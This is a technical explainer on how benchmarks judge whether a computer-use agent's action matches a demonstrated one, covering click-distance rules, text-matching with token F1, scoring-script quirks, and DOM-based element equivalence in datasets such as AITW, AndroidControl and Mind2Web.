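# Judging whether an agent's action has the same effect as a demonstrated one

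## What it means for two actions to have the same effect

A computer-use agent is a program that operates other software on a person's behalf. The person gives an instruction in ordinary words, such as "find a hotel in Leeds for Friday", and the agent carries it out by clicking, typing, scrolling or calling functions that the software offers. Most of these agents now run on a language model or a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Anyone building or comparing these agents needs to know whether each one acts correctly at each step. An easy way to check is to record a person doing the task once and compare the agent's actions with the recording.

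Software often offers several ways to do the same thing. Suppose someone has typed a query into a search box. In the recording, the person then clicks the magnifier icon beside the box, while the agent presses Enter. Both actions bring up the same page of results, but one is recorded as a click with coordinates and the other as a key press. A scorer that compares the actions as recorded will mark the agent wrong. Whether the agent was wrong depends on what "the same" means, and the people who design these comparisons mean at least three different things by it.

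### Demonstrations, steps and actions

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes computer use in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The computer's state is everything happening in it at a given moment, including processes with no window. The agent receives only an observation, which is a partial view of that state. For instance, a screenshot may show the application in the foreground but not what is running behind it. The agent picks an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a new observation. A sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory.

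A demonstration is a trajectory recorded while someone or something, usually a person, completes a task. Each step consists of a recorded screen and the action that followed it. The demonstration's action at a given step is the reference action, and the agent's action at that step is the candidate action. An equivalence test is any procedure that decides whether the candidate action counts as the same as the reference action.

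*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes how such a test usually runs. At each step of the recording, the model receives the recorded history and predicts an action, which the evaluator scores against the reference action. The evaluator then moves on to the next recorded screen, whatever the model predicted. Because nobody carries out the predicted action, the evaluator has to infer its result.

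An action has a type and usually arguments. The arguments are a point on the screen in `click(x, y)`, a string in `type(text)`, and a page element in `click(e)`. Agents differ in which action types they have. One phone agent may have a single command for opening an app, while another has to find the icon and tap it. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning* scores only the steps where the predicted action exists in both the benchmark's vocabulary and the model's. This avoids penalizing the model unfairly for such differences, but it doesn't determine whether opening an app and tapping its icon count as the same action.

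To refer to an element such as the magnifier icon, a test needs some description of the page. The fullest is the document object model (DOM), the tree of elements, attributes and pieces of text from which a browser builds the page. According to *Document Object Model (DOM)* on MDN, a reference site for web developers, the nodes of this tree can also carry event handlers, pieces of code that run when somebody clicks. The browser derives a simpler tree from the DOM, called the accessibility tree, for screen readers and similar tools. Each object in it has a name, a description, a role and a state, according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*. A bounding box is cruder, giving only the rectangle on the screen that an annotation assigns to the element. The magnifier icon might therefore be a `button` element in the DOM, an object with the role "button" and the name "Search" in the accessibility tree,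 and a square forty pixels wide on the screenshot. None of these descriptions records what happens after a click, though the DOM comes closest.

In the search example, pressing Enter and clicking the magnifier icon have the same effect partly by design. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, a chapter of the HTML standard, requires browsers that let users submit a form by pressing Enter in a text field to fire a click event at the form's default button, unless that button is disabled. The default button is the first submit button in the page tree that belongs to the form. If the magnifier icon is that button, pressing Enter triggers a click on it.

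### Three standards

Under the same-target standard, the candidate action must be the same type of action on the same element, with the same content. Step scores of this kind are still in use. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), the action type must be correct, a click must land inside the target element's bounding box, typed text must match the annotated text, and a scroll must go in the annotated direction. By this standard, two clicks on different corners of the magnifier are the same action, and pressing Enter instead is an error.

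Under the same-result standard, a candidate action is a same-effect action if it leaves the software in the state that the reference action would have produced. Pressing Enter now passes, and so does clicking a different link to the same page. Such duplicate links are common. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) mentions the commit list of a code-hosting site, where an author's name appears repeatedly and every copy leads to the same profile.

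The valid-step standard is looser still, since the candidate action need only advance the task. For example, if the agent corrects a typo in the query before submitting it, the resulting screen differs from the recorded one, but the step is still valid. *GUI-Libra* (2026) considers one state with three possible actions: the demonstrated one, another valid one, and an invalid one. A score that credits only the demonstrated action marks both of the others wrong. As a hypothetical example, an agent that picks the demonstrated action half the time and the valid alternative the other half scores 50%, though it never makes a mistake. An agent that picks the demonstrated action 60% of the time and the invalid one otherwise scores higher, at 60%, though it makes a mistake 40% of the time.

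An action with the same target as the demonstrated one has the same result, and an action with the same result is a valid step, but the reverse isn't true in either case. The first claim holds only if "target" means the thing that the action sets off, which a bounding box only approximates. Yuan and colleagues found clicks outside the box that did what a click on the target does, and inert patches inside boxes where a click does nothing. A test that accepts any point in the box will therefore accept some clicks that fail the same-result standard. The second claim holds only if the demonstrated step was correct. People make mistakes while recording, and an action with the same effect as a mistake is also a mistake.

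### The same result, stated formally

Write o(s, a) for the outcome of action a in state s. Two actions a and b are equivalent in s when

o(s, a) = o(s, b).

For a fixed s, this relation sorts the available actions into groups that each have a single outcome, and the equivalence test checks whether the candidate action is in the reference action's group. In the search example, one group contains pressing Enter and clicking any live point on the magnifier icon. Another, probably much larger, contains every click on an empty part of the page, since those clicks all do nothing. This second group causes problems when the target is given as a bounding box instead of a recorded click. Yuan and colleagues, who apply the definition to clicks, take the target's outcome to be the most frequent outcome among the points inside the box, excluding "nothing happened", and use the centre of the box to break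 ties. A click then counts as correct at any point with that outcome, so the correct region need not be a rectangle or even a single piece.

Whether two actions have the same effect depends on the state, s in the formula. If a form has no submit button, the HTML rule is that Enter still submits it when it has one text field but does nothing when it has two. If another submit button comes earlier in the page tree, Enter activates that button instead of the magnifier. The keyboard matters too on phones. HTMHell's *Submit to the Quirks of HTML* (2024) points out that the key resembling Enter on Android's default keyboard submits a form only from its last text field, and otherwise moves the cursor to the next one. Because Enter and the icon can be equivalent on one page at one moment and not on another, a single table of interchangeable actions for all software will be wrong in some cases.

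It may also be impossible to tell from a screenshot whether two actions have the same effect. The order of the submit buttons in the page tree is part of the state, but the screenshot doesn't show it. Pressing Enter and clicking the icon can therefore be equivalent on one page but not on another whose screenshot is identical.

### Which parts of the state count

If the formula requires the complete resulting states to be equal, it almost never holds. The click leaves the mouse pointer on the icon, while the key press leaves it where it was. The clock in the corner has also advanced, and the server has logged a different line. Even the reference action, repeated a second later, would not match itself. So o(s, a) has to be a partial description of the result, and someone must choose what it includes. On a shopping site, adding an item to the basket counts as a change, but the clock advancing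 does not.

The basket and the clock are easy cases, but others call for a decision that reasonable people could make differently. Yuan and colleagues watch each page while it is idle and exclude the parts that change on their own. They count it as an outcome when a text field gains the focus, but not when any other element does. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents that serve older adults, merges recordings of the same task into one graph, so it has to define when two screens are the same state. It uses the interface's signature, certain anchor texts, the app's package information and features of the components on screen. Image buttons also require a decision. When a user clicks one, the HTML standard has the browser add the click's coordinates to the data it submits, so two clicks three pixels apart on the same magnifier icon send different requests. The difference doesn't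 matter for a search, but if the image were a map on which the user picks a location, the coordinates would be the whole content of the action.

Ravindran and Barto's *SMDP Homomorphisms* offers a principled way, at least in theory, to choose which features of a state to keep and which to ignore. The kept features must be enough to predict the reward and their own next values. To find them, one starts with the features the reward depends on, then adds whatever those features depend on, and continues until nothing new turns up. This procedure removes the clock from the description of a shopping task but keeps it for a task about setting a timer. Designers of real applications rarely have a chart of these dependencies, so they mostly use judgement. Including too much in the description makes actions that do the same thing look different, while including too little, such as only a note that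 "the page changed", makes nearly all actions look the same.

Reinforcement learning has long used this kind of equivalence for a different purpose, to shrink a problem before solving it. It models the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In *Approximate Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto define an MDP homomorphism as a map from a large MDP onto a smaller one. It sends each state s to a state f(s), and each action a available in s to an action g_s(a), while preserving the reward and the probability of landing in each group of merged states. Two state-action pairs with the same image are equivalent and have the same optimal value. In their example, a grid symmetrical about its diagonal, going east from cell A is equivalent to going north from cell B because both moves lead to equivalent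 cells one step nearer the goal. The subscript in g_s is needed because the translation of actions may depend on the state, as with the Enter key. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) restates the idea as an equivalence relation on state-action pairs, and *Using Forwards-Backwards Models to Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (2022) uses it to reduce the number of pairs whose value a learner has to estimate. An equivalence test needs only the case of one state and two actions. Equal value is not enough for such a test, because two actions can be equally good but lead to different places, and this is how the same-result and valid-step standards differ. Ravindran and Barto also acknowledge that exact equivalence is often too strict. If east succeeds nine times in ten and north eight times in ten, the two can still be merged, with a loss in performance that they bound by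 the largest mismatches in reward and transition probability. A test on a live website, where the adverts change with every load, needs similar tolerance.

### How far the choice moves the score

In *CoCo-Agent*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2024) trained a smartphone agent and scored it on AITW, a collection of 715,000 recorded phone episodes. Their automatic scoring rule was a fairly lenient version of the same-target standard. It counted a tap as correct if it fell in the same element's box as the recorded tap, or no more than 14% of the screen away from it. Typed text was correct if it contained the recorded text, and a scroll was correct if its main direction matched.

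They then examined the 118 predictions that differed from the label in the first 500 steps of AITW's General subset. For each, they looked at the goal, the previous action, the current screen and the next recorded screen. They found that 54 predictions strictly contradicted the episode and 64 were consistent with the goal. Of those 64, 25 could lead to a screen similar to the next recorded one. Their own example is a search box, where pressing Enter, clicking the magnifier icon and clicking a suitable query suggestion all bring up the results once the query is entered.

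The error rate under each standard follows by subtraction.

| Standard | Steps that count as errors (of 500) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same target | 118 | 23.6% |
| Same resulting state | 118 − 25 = 93 | 18.6% |
| Valid step | 118 − 64 = 54 | 10.8% |

The agent's behaviour is identical in all three rows, but its error rate falls by more than half from top to bottom. Changing the standard from same target to same result adds 5 points to its score, while the version of CoCo-Agent trained on all of AITW at once led the next-best system on General by 2.7 points. The ranking may still be right, since the rival systems would presumably also gain from a looser standard, but it is hard to say how much they would gain because nobody checked their rejected steps by hand.

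The 500 steps were consecutive and came from one subset, so they are not a random sample. They were a little easier than usual, since the agent matched the label on 76.4% of them, against about 70% in the whole subset. Ma and colleagues were also grading their own agent, and they judged from screenshots what an action would lead to instead of carrying it out, which would have settled the matter. "Consistent with the goal" is a weaker criterion than "advances the task", and a pointless but harmless scroll might meet it. The researchers examined only the rejected predictions, so if the 14% allowance accepted a tap on the wrong control, that tap still counts as a success in every row. The last two points make the agent look better, so 10.8% is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of its invalid steps. The differences between the rows are more reliable, but even the 5 points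 between same target and same result rest on just 25 judgements.

### False rejection and false acceptance

An equivalence test makes a false rejection when it rejects an action that meets the chosen standard, and a false acceptance when it accepts one that does not. The same decision can be correct under one standard and an error under another. For example, rejecting the Enter key is correct under the same-target standard but is a false rejection under the same-result standard. If the agent taps a query suggestion that adds a useful word to the search and brings up different results, accepting that action is a false acceptance under the same-result standard but is correct under the valid-step standard. A test's error rate therefore means little unless its designers say which standard they used to judge it.

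The hand check gives a rough example. Assume that all 382 predictions that matched the label were correct. Then 407 steps met the same-result standard, and the automatic rule rejected 25 of them, a false rejection rate of 6.1%. Under the valid-step standard, 446 steps were acceptable and the rule rejected 64, or 14.3%. The check doesn't measure false acceptances, because that would have required reviewing the 382 matching predictions.

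Which error does more harm depends on what the verdict is used for. When the purpose is to compare agents, false rejections distort the comparison because they lower some scores more than others. An agent whose habits resemble those of the people who made the recordings will lose less than one that tends to use keyboard shortcuts. *Act2Intention* (2026) acknowledges this problem. Its step score counts pressing the system's back button as a mismatch when the recording used the back button inside the app, so the benchmark keeps that score for fine-grained diagnosis and measures task completion separately. Even in diagnosis, false rejections can lead engineers to spend time on faults that the agent doesn't have.

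Both errors affect training. *GUI-Libra* argues that if only the demonstrated action is rewarded, the agent may concentrate its probability on that action and explore other valid ones less. This does no visible harm while the agent stays on the recorded path. Over a long task, however, it will eventually make a mistake and reach screens that the demonstrations barely cover, without having learned how to recover. False acceptance does more direct harm, because rewarding a wrong action trains the agent to take it more often.

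In other uses, one kind of error matters more than the other. A team that filters an agent's past runs for good training examples can discard some good ones if it has plenty, and should worry more about bad ones that get through. The difference is greatest when the test controls what the agent may do, for instance when the agent may proceed alone if its action has the same effect as a step in an approved procedure, but must otherwise wait for a person. A false rejection then takes up a few seconds of someone's attention, while a false acceptance could let the agent click "Pay in instalments" when the approved step was to click "Pay".

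## Matching clicks by position and typed text by wording

Most offline benchmarks compare actions in two stages. The scorer first checks that the candidate and reference actions have the same type. If they do, it applies a rule for that type: a distance or a box for clicks, a direction for scrolls, a string comparison for typed text. An action without arguments, such as going to the home screen, passes on its type alone. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) still score phone agents this way in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*. The method needs only the recording and the agent's answer, so it is easy to run and gives the same result every time.

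The two stages catch different mistakes. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Grounding and Reasoning for MLLM-Powered GUI Agents with Query-Oriented Pivot Tasks*, report them separately for a vision-language model they trained on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks. When the model was given only the overall goal, its action type matched on 80.4% of steps and its whole action on 65.2%. So about 20% of steps failed the type check, and about 15% passed it but failed the rule for the type. A looser distance or text rule can change the result only for steps in that 15%. If the agent presses Enter where the person clicked the magnifier icon, the step fails the type check, so loosening those rules won't make it match.

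### Android in the Wild: a distance or a shared box

The best-known click rule comes from *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023), which released the AITW phone dataset with code that compares actions. As in Ma and colleagues' scoring of CoCo-Agent on this dataset, two taps match if they are within 14% of the screen of each other or in the same box. The code enlarges each detected box to 240% of its size before checking. Two scrolls match if both are mainly vertical or both mainly horizontal, so a scroll up matches a scroll down.

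The matching is loose because AITW has no accessibility trees, and its boxes come from text recognition and an icon detector, whose output Rawles and colleagues describe as noisy. A box may surround only a button's label instead of the whole button, which is presumably why the code enlarges it. In the standard test set, 33% of episodes include at least one tap where the detectors found no element, and for those taps only the distance rule is available.

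The distance rule can accept taps on the wrong item. If each coordinate is divided by the screen's length in that direction, a distance of 0.14 on a phone screen 2,400 pixels high permits a vertical miss of 0.14 × 2,400 = 336 pixels. In a list with rows 160 pixels high, a tap two rows from the target is 320 pixels off, a distance of 0.133, so it passes. The rule therefore accepts five rows, the right one plus two above it and two below. Fifteen such rows fill the screen, so an agent that picked a row at random would pass a third of the time when the target is near the middle.

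The enlarged box can match taps that are even farther apart. If the 240% applies to both width and height, a box one row high grows from 160 to 384 pixels and extends 112 pixels into the rows above and below. As worded, the rule requires only that some box contain both taps, and it needn't be the target's. A recorded tap 100 pixels above the original box would therefore match a candidate tap 100 pixels below it, although the two are 360 pixels apart and on different rows.

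### AndroidControl: the target's own box

AndroidControl can use a stricter rule because it stores the accessibility tree for every screen. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) collected its 15,283 demonstrations in 833 apps for *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*. In their scoring, a click or long press matches if its point lies inside the bounding box of the element the person pressed. Typing must also target the right element. All other details, including typed text and scroll directions, must be identical, apart from two exceptions described below.

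They print the element list for one settings screen, where the Wi-Fi switch is directly above the Bluetooth switch. Both switches are on, and their centres are 226 pixels apart. On any screen taller than about 1,610 pixels, the 14% rule would accept an agent that turned off Wi-Fi when the person had turned off Bluetooth. AndroidControl's rule would reject it, because the switches' boxes don't overlap.

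A box can also be too small. The recording holds each click's coordinates but doesn't identify the element clicked, so Li and colleagues take the smallest element in the tree that contains the click. If the person tapped the word "Bluetooth" on that screen, the target is probably the label, which is 256 by 81 pixels. Tapping the second line of text in the same entry, just below the label, would probably open the same page, but the scorer would count it as an error because it is outside the label's box. If no element contains the click, the scorer drops the step. Even a well-chosen box can exclude points that work and include points that do nothing, as Yuan and colleagues found. Matching on an element's attributes, which the next section covers, avoids some of these errors.

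Li and colleagues also wrote two exceptions to the type check by hand. They treat pressing the system's Back button as equivalent to clicking an on-screen "Back" button, and opening an app by command as equivalent to clicking an element whose text matches the app's name.

The first exception could matter a lot. Li and colleagues' most fully trained model, given only the overall goal, chose a click on 23.9% of the steps where the person had pressed the system's Back button. Some of those clicks may have landed on a Back arrow, and the exception would count those as matches. The breakdown covers only action types, so it doesn't show how many did.

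Both exceptions apply regardless of the phone's state. While the on-screen keyboard is open, the system's Back button normally closes the keyboard, but the arrow in the corner of the app usually leaves the page. In an app store, clicking an app's name opens its store page instead of the app. In each case, the exception would wrongly accept an action whose result differs from that of the demonstrated one.

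Hand-written exceptions also cover only the cases someone thought of. AITW has an Enter action but no exception that pairs it with a search icon. AndroidControl avoids this problem because its action set has no Enter key. Li and colleagues acknowledge that offline scoring gives no credit for other routes through a task.

### One threshold, several meanings

Papers from 2026 still use these rules, but with different thresholds and units. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a point within 14% of the screen, following the criteria of GUI-R1, an earlier agent with a released scoring script. *MAGA* (2026), which merges separate phone, desktop and web agents into one, requires a click to be within 0.07 times the shorter side of the screen and each end of a drag to be within 0.14 times that side.

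The unit used to set the permitted miss can matter as much as the number. The permitted misses below are for the same 1,080 by 2,400 screen, with the recorded tap in the middle of a row 160 pixels high.

| Threshold | Unit | Vertical miss | Horizontal miss | Row centres accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | each side's own length | 336 px | 151 px | 5 |
| 0.14 | shorter side | 151 px | 151 px | 1 |
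| 0.07 | each side's own length | 168 px | 76 px | 3 |
| 0.07 | shorter side | 76 px | 76 px | 1 |

The first rule accepts an area about nine times as large as the last. A threshold of 0.14 reported without its unit could refer to either of two rules. One accepts taps two rows away, and the other rejects a tap at the centre of the next row.

The 14% rule began on phones, where controls have to be big enough for a finger. Fan and colleagues, following GUI-R1, also apply it to websites and desktop programs. On a 1,920 by 1,080 monitor, 14% of the height is 151 pixels. If the menu items are 30 pixels high, an agent can click an item five places from the right one and still pass.

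A tighter threshold removes some of these false acceptances but adds false rejections. Suppose the person presses the left end of a wide "Continue" button and the agent presses its middle, 400 pixels away. Both presses have the same effect, but the click rule in *MAGA* rejects the agent's press because it has no box to fall back on. The same rule is much safer than AITW's for small controls packed closely together. No single distance suits both cases, and where the recording includes a reliable box, I expect it to work better than any distance.

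Scroll rules vary too. On the web, *MAGA* compares only the direction. On phones and desktops it also checks positions, and where the scroll has no stated direction, both ends must be within 0.14 of the recorded ones. A rule that checks only the direction will match a short scroll that leaves the wanted button out of sight with a long one that reveals it. Datasets can also define direction differently. According to Fan and colleagues, AndroidControl records which way the content moves, while the training data of one critic model they tested records which way the finger moves. Someone who combines such datasets without converting one of them will mark correct scrolls as errors.

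### Typed text

AndroidControl requires typed text to be identical to the recording. Given only the overall goal, the model that Li and colleagues trained got the arguments right in 75.9% of the cases where it correctly chose to type. The remaining quarter could include wrong words, wrong fields and harmless rewordings, which an exact-match rule can't distinguish.

Fan and colleagues relax the rule slightly on Multimodal-Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, by ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. This does no harm in most search boxes, but it would in a password field.

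GUI-R1's criteria and *MAGA* go further and accept text that partly overlaps with the recording. They measure the overlap with token F1, where a token is roughly a word:

F1 = 2 × (tokens in common) / (tokens in the candidate + tokens in the reference).

Identical texts score 1 and texts with no word in common score 0. Suppose the person typed "flights to Boston on Friday" and the agent typed "flights to Austin on Friday". Four of the five words agree, so F1 is 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.8. Both rules accept the agent's query, although it will bring up flights to the wrong city. The agent could get two of the five words wrong and still score 0.6.

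Even the choice between "at least 0.5" and "above 0.5" can change the verdict. If the person searched the contacts for "Anna Smith" and the agent searched for "Anna Jones", F1 is exactly 0.5, so GUI-R1's criteria accept the agent's search and *MAGA* rejects it.

Dates cause the opposite problem. "12 March 2026" and "2026-03-12" are the same day, and many forms would treat them alike, but an exact comparison rejects the pair. Their token F1 score depends on how the script splits the text. If it splits only at spaces, the two dates have no token in common and score 0. If it also splits at hyphens, they share "12" and "2026" and score 0.67, which passes. However, "12 April 2026" shares the same two tokens with "2026-03-12", so the rule accepts that wrong date too. Token F1 also ignores word order. If the script splits at slashes, "03/12/2026" and "12/03/2026" score 1, though they are almost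 nine months apart when read in the same format.

A better text rule would depend on what the text is for. It could convert dates to one format before comparing them, compare amounts as numbers, and require an exact match for passwords and order codes. Search queries would remain difficult, because a word's importance depends on the task. Even the date conversion assumes that the field accepts both formats, and many don't.

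### What the scoring script counts

Scoring code can differ from the rule readers have in mind. Fan and colleagues found several surprises in GUI-R1's script while testing their own method, Bel, which samples several actions from an agent and picks the one most likely to be right.

The step score ignores the name of the action. A point close enough to the recorded click counts as right whether the agent clicks there, hovers there or declares the task finished there. Under this scoring, Bel improved the average step score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, by 12.1 points. Also requiring the right action name raised the measured improvement to 15.9 points.

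The script also excludes from the step score any step whose reference action has neither a click target nor an argument, such as stopping, waiting, going back or pressing a key. For GUI-R1-3B, this excluded 888 evaluation steps, or roughly 9%. As a result, an agent loses no points for carrying on after the task is finished, though it will usually lose points for stopping too early, because the recording has a click or some text at that step.

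Malformed answers can also earn credit. The script could not read an action in 17% to 43% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers on each of the six test sets, mostly because the model copied placeholder text from the prompt or used the wrong kind of quotation marks. The script still searched those answers for a point or some text and scored what it found. It counted 486 of the 2,345 such answers on scored steps (21%) as right, although a live system with the same parser would have carried out none of them.

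Another flaw is that the script leaves an action category out of the denominator if an agent gets every step in it wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 steps are scrolls. An agent that gets 600 of the other steps right and every scroll wrong scores 600 out of 950, or 63.2%. If it then gets one scroll right, its score falls to 601 out of 1,000, or 60.1%. Fan and colleagues put the missing categories back, which changed only one of their step scores on the complete test sets.

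Those four quirks can all raise a score, but a fifth, in GUI-R1's script for ScreenSpot-Pro, lowers it. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate a named element on a high-resolution screen. The script shrinks the 81 largest of the benchmark's 1,581 screenshots before the model sees them. It then compares the model's point, in pixels of the smaller image, with a box in pixels of the original, so a model that points to the right place can fail.

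Fan and colleagues tested all their methods on the same sampled actions, so most of these quirks apply to every method. The risk is greater when comparing scores from different papers, because two scripts described as using a 14% rule may count different steps.

### Why people passed more episodes

Rawles and colleagues checked their rule against human judgement. They accepted some loss of accuracy by matching offline, because watching an agent live takes constant attention and can lead to mistakes. The rule gives each episode a partial score, which is the share of steps that match, and a complete score, which requires every step to match.

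To check complete matching against human judgment, Rawles and colleagues ran their best agent live on tasks in Google's apps, with an average of 86.5 episodes from each of four test splits. A person passed an episode only if every action was correct and the agent reached the goal. People typically passed more episodes than complete matching did. The researchers attribute this to tasks having several valid solutions. For example, their rule treats pressing the system's Back button and pressing an app's own back button as different actions.

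Complete matching magnifies this problem, because a single false rejection fails the whole episode. In Ma and colleagues' hand check of CoCo-Agent, their rule rejected about 14% of the steps that were consistent with the goal. If the rejections were independent, an agent whose every step was acceptable would match a whole episode of 6.5 steps, the AITW average, only roughly 37% of the time (0.857^6.5). The true figure is likely to be higher because rejections probably cluster, since an agent that uses the app's own back button will use it repeatedly.

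The partial score was more reliable, tending to rise and fall with the human verdict across the four splits. Rawles and colleagues consider it a reliable approximation, especially for short tasks. It can therefore be used to rank versions of one agent, but results from a single agent on four splits are weak evidence that it can rank agents with different habits. Each human success rate is also uncertain by up to ten percentage points either way, because each split has only about 86 episodes.

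Rawles and colleagues describe the complete score as a lower bound on the true success rate. It was one for this agent, but the rule does not guarantee this. The 14% tolerance accepts a tap two rows away, so it can pass an episode in which the agent opened the wrong message. An agent that often misses by a row or two could get a higher score under the rule than a person would give it.

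## Matching elements by page structure and attributes

Suppose someone records a demonstration in an online shop by clicking a product's photo, and the agent clicks the product's name underneath. The clicks may be hundreds of pixels apart and in different bounding boxes, so a strict position rule rejects the agent's click. But if the photo and the name link to the same address, both clicks open the same page. A structural test compares elements using link addresses and similar information in the HTML.

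### Six checks on two elements

If both clicks happen on the same page in the same state, and the DOM node under each is known, the test can run six checks, starting with those that give the strongest evidence.

If both clicks hit the same node, they almost always do the same thing. The exceptions are elements that use the position of the click, such as maps, sliders and image buttons.

Different nodes may still belong to one control. A button often contains an icon and some text, each with its own node. When a user clicks the icon, the browser normally runs any click handlers on the icon and then those on the elements around it, including the button. The test should therefore climb from each node to the nearest clickable element and compare the two elements it reaches. Checking only whether one node is inside the other's clickable area could match clicks that have different effects. For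 example, a product card may open the product wherever the user clicks, except on a small heart that saves the product to a wish list. The heart is inside the card, but the climb from the heart stops at the heart, so the test treats the two clicks as different.

A form label can be tied to a control elsewhere on the page by the control's `id`, or to a control it wraps around. Clicking the label then ticks the checkbox or puts the cursor in the text field, just as clicking the control would. This holds only for clicks, since typed text has to go into the field. Links inside a label are an exception. In "I accept the terms", for example, clicking a linked "terms" opens the terms. Climbing to the nearest clickable element before matching labels to controls catches this case.

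Two links with the same address normally open the same page. On 85 pages of Gitea, a code-hosting application, Yuan and colleagues found that 566 of 4,436 working targets had a duplicate link, while 86 had an equivalent label or control. Before comparing addresses, the test should expand relative ones and remove session tokens. It should also check whether either link opens a new tab or downloads a file. The test should make an exception for `#`, which developers often use as a placeholder address in links that run a script, because two such links may have different effects.

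Two buttons that submit the same form to the same address by the same method usually have the same effect. But a button can add its own name and value to the submitted data. "Save" and "Save and add another" may differ only in this way, so the test has to compare names and values too. The test can also treat pressing Enter as a click on the form's default button, following the HTML rule described earlier.

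The weakest evidence is a shared role and accessible name, such as two buttons called "Delete". This shows only that a screen reader would announce the elements in the same way. Yuan and colleagues wrote 3,586 instructions for Gitea that named an element by its role and text, and 494 of them matched more than one element on the page. When they clicked the matching elements, the outcomes differed in 301 of the 494 cases (61%). One page, for example, has three Delete links, each for a different issue label. A test that accepted every such match would wrongly accept many actions.

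As an algorithm, the sequence is:

```
compare(a, b):     # nodes under two clicks, same page and state
  if a is b: return SAME

  A = nearest clickable element at or above a
  B = nearest clickable element at or above b
  if A or B is missing: return UNKNOWN
  if A is B: return SAME

  if A is a label with a control, A = that control
  if B is a label with a control, B = that control
  if A is B: return SAME

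  if A and B are links with the same full address (not "#")
     and the same tab and download settings: return SAME

  if A and B submit the same form with the same address,
     method, name and value: return SAME

  if A and B have the same role and name: return REVIEW
  return UNKNOWN
```

The algorithm never returns "different", because two elements with nothing in common in the markup can still run the same script. A benchmark with yes-or-no scoring needs a rule for UNKNOWN, and counting it as a mismatch produces false rejections.

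### A worked example

Here is part of a shop page:

```html
<div class="card">
  <a href="/p/teapot"><img src="teapot.jpg" alt="Blue teapot"></a>
  <h3><a href="/p/teapot">Blue teapot</a></h3>
  <input type="checkbox" id="c7" name="compare" value="7">
  <label for="c7">Compare</label>
</div>
```

If the person clicks the photo and the agent clicks the title, the test starts with two different nodes, the `img` and the second `a`. It climbs from the `img` to the first `a`, so the clickable elements differ too. Neither is a label, but both link to `/p/teapot`, so the test returns SAME. Such pairs are common in shops. On Oscar, an open-source shop, Yuan and colleagues found that 27.5% of working targets had an equivalent elsewhere on the page, including product photos and titles that open the same page.

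If the person ticks the checkbox and the agent clicks the word "Compare", the test replaces the label with the control whose `id` is `c7` and again returns SAME. Suppose instead that the agent ticks the "Compare" checkbox on the next card, which is for a red teapot. The role and name match, so the test returns REVIEW. Accepting the match would be a mistake, because the agent has picked the wrong teapot.

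The result for the photo and the title depends on the `href` attributes. Without them, the two links share only a role and a name, because the photo's alternative text is also "Blue teapot". The test would then return REVIEW for this harmless substitution, just as it does for the mistake with the red teapot.

### How Mind2Web scores a step

Mind2Web, the source of the Multimodal-Mind2Web dataset mentioned earlier, is a collection of 2,350 recorded tasks on 137 real websites. Each step has a target element and an operation, which is to click, type or select an option. In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) accept the node the annotator chose, the nearest clickable element that contains it, and every visible descendant of that element inside its box on the rendered page.

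In the shop example, if the person clicked the photo, the rule accepts the `img` and the link around it but rejects the title. If the person ticked the checkbox, the rule rejects the label. The rule can also accept elements it shouldn't. If the whole card were clickable and the person clicked its background, the rule would count every visible element inside the card as correct, including a wish-list heart.

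Deng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which the climb ended at a different element from the annotated one, and concluded that the rule was valid. They don't report how many errors they found. Even if they found none, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

According to Mind2Web's dataset card, each step stores its acceptable elements in a field called `pos_candidates`, with flags for the annotator's original target and the element that the climb reached. Other elements go in `neg_candidates`. `pos_candidates` can be empty because it includes only elements that survive an automatic cleaning of the page. This cleaning cuts the average page from 1,135 elements to 580 and keeps the target in 94.7% of the training data. When the list is empty, an agent that has to choose from the cleaned page cannot give a correct answer.

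Deng and colleagues combine two scores for each step. Element accuracy is 1 if the agent's element is on the acceptable list and 0 otherwise. Operation F1 is the token F1 described earlier, applied to the operation and its value together. A step succeeds only if both the element and the operation are correct, and a task succeeds only if all its steps succeed.

| Candidate action | Element accuracy | Operation F1 | Step success |
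|---|---|---|---|
| Type "New York" in the departure field | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Type "York" in the departure field | 1 | 0.8 | No |
| Type "New York" in the destination field | 0 | 1 | No |

The step scores are averaged within each task and then across tasks, so a step in a short task counts for more than a step in a long one.

Most failures of Deng and colleagues' best model came from choosing the wrong element. On new tasks from familiar websites, its element accuracy was 55.1% and its step success rate 52.0%, so when it chose an acceptable element, it usually got the operation right. Changing the list of acceptable elements would therefore change its step success rate almost as much as its element accuracy. This isn't true of GPT-4o-mini, which had an element accuracy of 42.9% but a step success rate of only 17.4% in the UK AI Security Institute's *Mind2Web*, a reimplementation of the benchmark.

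Mind2Web's final dataset also records a click whether the annotator clicked an element, hovered over it or pressed Enter on it. In the earlier search example, if the person selected the search box and pressed Enter, the reference action becomes a click on the box. An agent then passes if it clicks the box, which only puts the cursor there, but fails if it clicks the magnifier icon and brings up the results, unless the icon is on the acceptable list. The dataset keeps the original operation in a field called `original_op`, so a scorer could still tell the three actions apart, but the dataset card marks the field as unused.

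### The missing link targets

In 2026, Yuan and colleagues looked for equivalent elements in Mind2Web using only the page annotations. They planned to use shared link targets and labels tied to controls, but the released pages lack almost all element attributes, including link targets, so they could use only the labels. With the labels, they found a visible equivalent for 1.3% of the 4,838 click steps they evaluated.

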